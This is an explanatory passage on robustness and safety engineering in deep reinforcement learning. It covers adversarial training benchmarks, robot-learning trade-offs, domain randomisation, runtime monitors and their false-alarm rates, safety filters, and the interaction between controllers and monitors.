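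Keeping actions constant may not be enough. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The wide bridge may be the better choice in fog, but a regulariser that only preserves current actions does not train the agent to switch to it. The agent has to learn how much bad observations reduce its total reward over a whole run.

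*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains both the agent and the adversary by reinforcement learning, alternating between them. This roughly doubles the number of steps in the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra steps with VALT. Since the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses, they can work out the adversary's best moves from the agent's value estimates. One version, VALT-EPS, shows the agent the worst permitted observation part of the time and a random permitted one otherwise. The other, VALT-SOFT, chooses observations at random but favours those expected to lead to lower reward.

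They combined VALT with soft actor-critic (SAC) and tested eight kinds of attack on four simulated bodies. The table gives the average reward without an attack and then under the most damaging one:

| Task | SAC | SAC with regulariser | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
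| Walker2d | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

VALT clearly helped in HalfCheetah and Ant, but the simple regulariser did better in Walker2d. In the other three tasks, both VALT versions also include the regulariser. A PPO policy with the regulariser was even more robust in Ant, at 3,196, but it trained for 10 million steps instead of 3 million. A stronger attack than the eight tested might lower any of these figures.

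The amount of reward lost through robust training also varied between tasks. In HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS scored 45 per cent lower than ordinary SAC without an attack. Even under random noise of the same size as the attack, ordinary SAC scored slightly higher, at 6,411 against 5,900. An engineer who expects sensor noise but no attacker would have little reason to use VALT there. But in Ant, random noise alone reduced ordinary SAC's score to 996, while VALT-SOFT still scored 6,552 and showed no loss of reward in the absence of noise.

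### Changes that no attacker chose

A certificate of robustness to tiny pixel changes may not help when the whole image becomes brighter or the camera tilts. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared ordinary Atari policies with policies trained by two robust methods, Zhang and colleagues' regulariser and a later method called RADIAL. She changed brightness and contrast, added compression artefacts, and blurred, rotated, shifted or slightly distorted the images. She concluded that ordinary policies are more robust.

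The evidence for this comes mainly from tests with changes of varying strength. For example, raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20, apparently on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, made an adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. A certificate for changes of 1/255 covers only one grey level, so the collapse does not contradict it, but it does show how little such a certificate covers.

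Another comparison, at fixed strengths, is much less clear. It covers six changes, two games and three kinds of policy, and in 35 of the 36 cases the policy's score fell by at least 80 per cent of the maximum possible drop. Korkmaz had used the same settings to show how badly ordinary policies do, so they left little room for a difference between the kinds of policy. Robust training did better in the one exception. Blurring the images of BankHeist lowered the score of the policy with the regulariser by 0.3 per cent of the maximum drop, against 98.3 per cent for the ordinary policy.

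Korkmaz suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them protects a policy from only one kind of change. The BankHeist result fits this explanation, since a policy that ignores fine detail should lose little when blurring removes it. But RADIAL, which trains against the same kind of perturbation, lost 98.5 per cent, so the explanation is incomplete.

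### The cost on a real robot

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured the drawbacks of robustness on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another maps 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movements.

For the second network, the researchers required that the robot never drive forward when something is directly in front of it. They added the worst-case loss over all such readings to the ordinary training loss, and used interval bounds to guarantee the result. Then they ran each network through seven scenarios, such as driving around a table:

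| Level | Readings for which driving forward is ruled out | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network that completed every scenario was also the unsafe one. Lechner and colleagues found readings that made it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres away. The networks with guarantees could not be made to do this, but those at levels 1 and 2 failed while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covers. A robot that never moves would satisfy all three guarantees, so such guarantees need to be accompanied by a test of usefulness. Chance may explain the difference between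 5 and 4 completed scenarios out of seven, but not the difference between 7 and 0.

The gesture network misclassified 2 gestures after ordinary training, 2 after training against changes of one grey level, and 18 after training against changes of two grey levels, which people cannot see.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined whether newer techniques had eliminated the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training. The team trained 456 models, including larger networks and vision transformers. In one task, the networks learned to drive from recordings made in summer and winter. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 simulated drives in those seasons without leaving the road, but none of the networks trained against large perturbations drove safely. Adversarial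 training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which no network had seen in training. This agrees with Korkmaz's conclusion, and here the changed conditions came from real recordings.

The gesture task gave a better trade-off. Accuracy under attack refers to changes of up to eight grey levels, and ordinary accuracy to a new set of images:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
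|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, with perturbed weights | 89.7% | 88.9% |

The last row combines a large vision transformer with a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Compared with the same transformer after ordinary training, it gained robustness without losing accuracy. Its accuracy was still about 5 points below that of the best ordinarily trained network, a small transformer with 94.1 per cent. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of adversarial training still outweigh the benefits. That fits their driving results but seems too pessimistic for the gesture task. In the laser task, larger networks gained only a few points, and no guaranteed network reached the 80 per cent accuracy the real robot had needed.

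### Varied environments and partners

Engineers can also vary the training conditions, such as lighting, friction, camera position or the behaviour of other agents. This *domain randomisation* makes rare states common in training, so errors in those states add more to the average loss.

Averaging over conditions can still produce an unsafe policy. Suppose training varies the car's braking force evenly between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and the policy observes only speed and distance. At 20 metres per second, the car must start braking at 55 metres with the weakest brakes and at 30 with the strongest. If it starts at distance $D$, anywhere between these limits, it comes too close to the obstacle with probability

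$$\frac{50}{D-5}-1.$$

If the penalty for coming too close equals the penalty for braking 32 metres too early, the average penalty is lowest at $D = 45$, where the car fails in a quarter of all cases. A heavier penalty for coming too close would move the boundary to 55 metres, which is safe but needlessly early when the brakes are good. A policy with memory could do better by testing the brakes gently and adapting to them.

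Varying the training conditions covers only the factors that engineers thought to vary, and even six factors with ten settings each give a million combinations. Training with varied partners helps in the same way and has the same limit. An agent that has trained with clockwise and anticlockwise cooks can learn to adapt to both, but the Go programs that trained against many attacks still lost to new ones.

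### Training at the edge of failure

Training can concentrate on the situations where a policy starts to fail, instead of varying everything. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) do this for vision-language-action models in *Where Success Breaks*. Their *failure boundary* divides deviations into those the current policy recovers from and those that end in failure. It differs from the decision boundary. It also differs from the edge of the losing set, because a better policy might recover where the current one fails.

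The method starts with 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. The model then attempts the tasks in a simulated copy of the workspace, where the software has the exact position of every object. The software divides each task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and calculates how far each attempt got. In a failed attempt, the stage that failed receives a reward $r$ of 0, and each completed stage receives a reward equal to the fraction of the task completed. Training makes the actions in a stage more likely if $2r-1$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. An extra term keeps the model close to the real demonstrations.

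This rule can penalise good actions. Suppose a task has three equally weighted stages, starting with a grasp, and the robot fails a fifth of the way through the second. It has completed 40 per cent of the task, so the first stage gets $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$, and training discourages a grasp that worked.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on one real robot arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and inserting a plug with about 3 millimetres of clearance. The unseen conditions had a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and random object positions. Success rates over 90 attempts were:

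| Model | Familiar conditions | Lead over PPO | Unseen conditions | Lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.4% | 3.3 points | 72.2% | 4.4 points |
| π0 | 78.9% | 1.1 points | 71.1% | 5.6 points |

The leads over PPO, which learned only from success or failure, amount to 3, 4, 1 and 5 more successes in 90 attempts. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The results suggest that practising near failure works at least about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but they are weak evidence that locating the failure is what helps.

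### How a runtime monitor works

Even a well-trained policy will meet situations that its training did not cover. A *runtime monitor* watches for them in three steps:

1. *Signal.* At every step, it calculates a number that should be high when the policy is unreliable.
2. *Threshold.* Engineers record this number in ordinary runs and choose a limit that it rarely exceeds.
3. *Fallback.* If the signal exceeds the limit, a simpler controller or a person takes over.

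One common signal is novelty, the distance between the current observation and the training data. It works well when a policy fails because it is far from familiar states, but it misses errors in familiar states and raises alarms in new situations that the policy would handle correctly. For example, it could raise an alarm when a car encounters a pink lorry for the first time, even if the car would brake correctly.

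Disagreement within an ensemble is another signal. Engineers train several networks from different random seeds and compare their actions or their estimates of future reward. This can work because separately trained networks can fail on different inputs. In Corsi and colleagues' navigation experiments, four agents rarely collided when they started near the unsafe inputs of the fifth. But networks can also share a mistake. Several separately trained Go programs were vulnerable to the same kind of cyclic attack, so they might have agreed on the wrong move.

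In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Rotman, Schapira and Tamar tested these signals on a policy that chose the picture quality for streamed video. The policy did better than simple rules when network conditions resembled those in training, but worse otherwise. The researchers compared three signals (novelty, disagreement between policies and disagreement between value estimates) and switched to a simple rule when the signal indicated uncertainty. In preliminary tests, this kept much of the benefit of learning while limiting the damage in unfamiliar conditions. However, streaming is a low-risk application, because a late switch causes only a few seconds of poor video and the simple rule is always available.

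If the signal hovers around the limit, control can alternate between the policy and the fallback, so the monitor needs a memory like the one that stopped vehicles from wavering in front of an obstacle. Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents some false alarms but delays the switch. The car with its boundary at 40 metres has five steps in which braking still works, so a monitor that waited for six alarms would act too late.

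### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one state in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous states and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. A million steps then contain:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous states | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 safe states | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if a share $p$ of states is dangerous, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

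$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Raising $t$ to 100 per cent would hardly change the result. $f$ would have to drop to about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of its present value, for half the alarms to be real.

At ten steps per second, this monitor raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. A mild fallback, such as easing off the accelerator for a moment, may be worth using even when 99 alarms in 100 are false. Emergency braking on a motorway every ten seconds would cause accidents. If the fallback is a request to a human operator, false alarms take up the operators' time, and a fleet can build up a backlog of requests like the one Waymo described after the San Francisco power cut.

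Distribution shift changes these figures. In the crosswind example, the share of steps in the faulty region rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. If 1 state in 100 is dangerous and the monitor is as accurate as before, exactly half its alarms are real. A monitor is therefore most informative when conditions are bad. But its false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary runs, and after a shift many harmless states will look unfamiliar too, so the share of alarms that are real would probably be lower than half.

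Missed failures are harder to measure than false alarms. To estimate a detection rate, engineers need examples of failures, and the ones they can collect may not resemble those that occur in use. A monitor can also miss errors that look normal. For example, a monitor based on KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning would have detected the cyclic attacks much too late.

### Filters that override single actions

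A monitor judges the situation, while a *safety filter* checks each action that the policy proposes and changes it only if necessary. It can use a barrier certificate, such as the car's remaining distance before full braking, $h = d - 5 - v^2/16$. If the policy proposes a braking strength of $b_\pi$ and the certificate requires $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, the smallest sufficient correction is

$$b = \max\Big\{b_\pi,\; 8\Big(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\Big)\Big\}.$$

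With $\alpha = 2$ and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter does not change the policy's actions until the distance falls to 40 metres. It requires braking at 4 metres per second squared at 35 metres, and full braking at 8 metres per second squared at 30 metres. A policy that brakes only at 15 metres would be safe with this filter, although its decision boundary would still be in the wrong place.

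The filter has no false alarms in the usual sense, but it depends on correct measurements and a correct model. If the camera does not detect the obstacle, $h$ is wrong and the filter lets the car continue. An independent distance sensor would help with this. On the wet road, a filter that first acts at 40 metres acts too late. Designing the filter for the weakest plausible brakes would help here.

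Other methods try to keep the policy among familiar states in the first place. When engineers train a policy on a fixed dataset, they can reward high estimated value but penalise actions that differ from those in the data:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. This prevents the policy from choosing an untried action because the network overestimates its value. Penalising trajectories that spread apart, as Young and Pugeault did, may have a similar effect. But a gust of wind or another driver can still push the policy into unfamiliar states. Familiar actions are also only as safe as the behaviour of the people or programs that produced the data.

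### When no safe fallback exists

A monitor that detects every danger still prevents no accidents if its alarms come only after the car has entered the losing set. If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 6 metres in that time, so the alarm has to come at 36 metres or earlier.

Some machines have no obvious fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. Stopping is usually safe for a car in a quiet street but not on a motorway, and the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco blocked fire engines. The fallback is also a policy with its own limits. A braking rule designed for dry roads fails in rain, as a neural network might, and possibly at the same moment.

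This objection does not apply where engineers can calculate the states from which the fallback succeeds, because they can set the monitor to act before the machine leaves those states. They then have to prove that the simple fallback is safe, but not the neural network. The objection is strongest where no one knows what these states are, for example in dense traffic, where the result of braking depends on the driver behind.

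### When a better controller weakens its monitor

Engineers usually improve a policy and its monitor separately, but a safer policy does not always make the combination safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested such a combination in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP 2022) by simulating a car with a neural controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. Further training of the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and the car as a whole could become less safe even when the controller on its own became safer.

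The arithmetic explains how this can happen. The numbers here are invented:

| | Dangerous situations | Caught by the monitor | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 |
| Retrained, case A | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 |
| Retrained, case B | 20 | 5 (25%) | 15 |

In case A, training removes only dangerous situations that the monitor would have caught. The monitor's detection rate drops from 90 to 50 per cent, but the number of accidents stays the same. In case B, training also creates a few new dangerous situations that the monitor misses, so accidents increase even though the controller causes far fewer dangerous situations overall.

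An update can therefore make the system safer despite a lower detection rate, or less safe despite a better controller, so engineers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every update. Estimating accidents from the old detection rate and the new rate of dangerous situations would predict 2 accidents in case B instead of 15.
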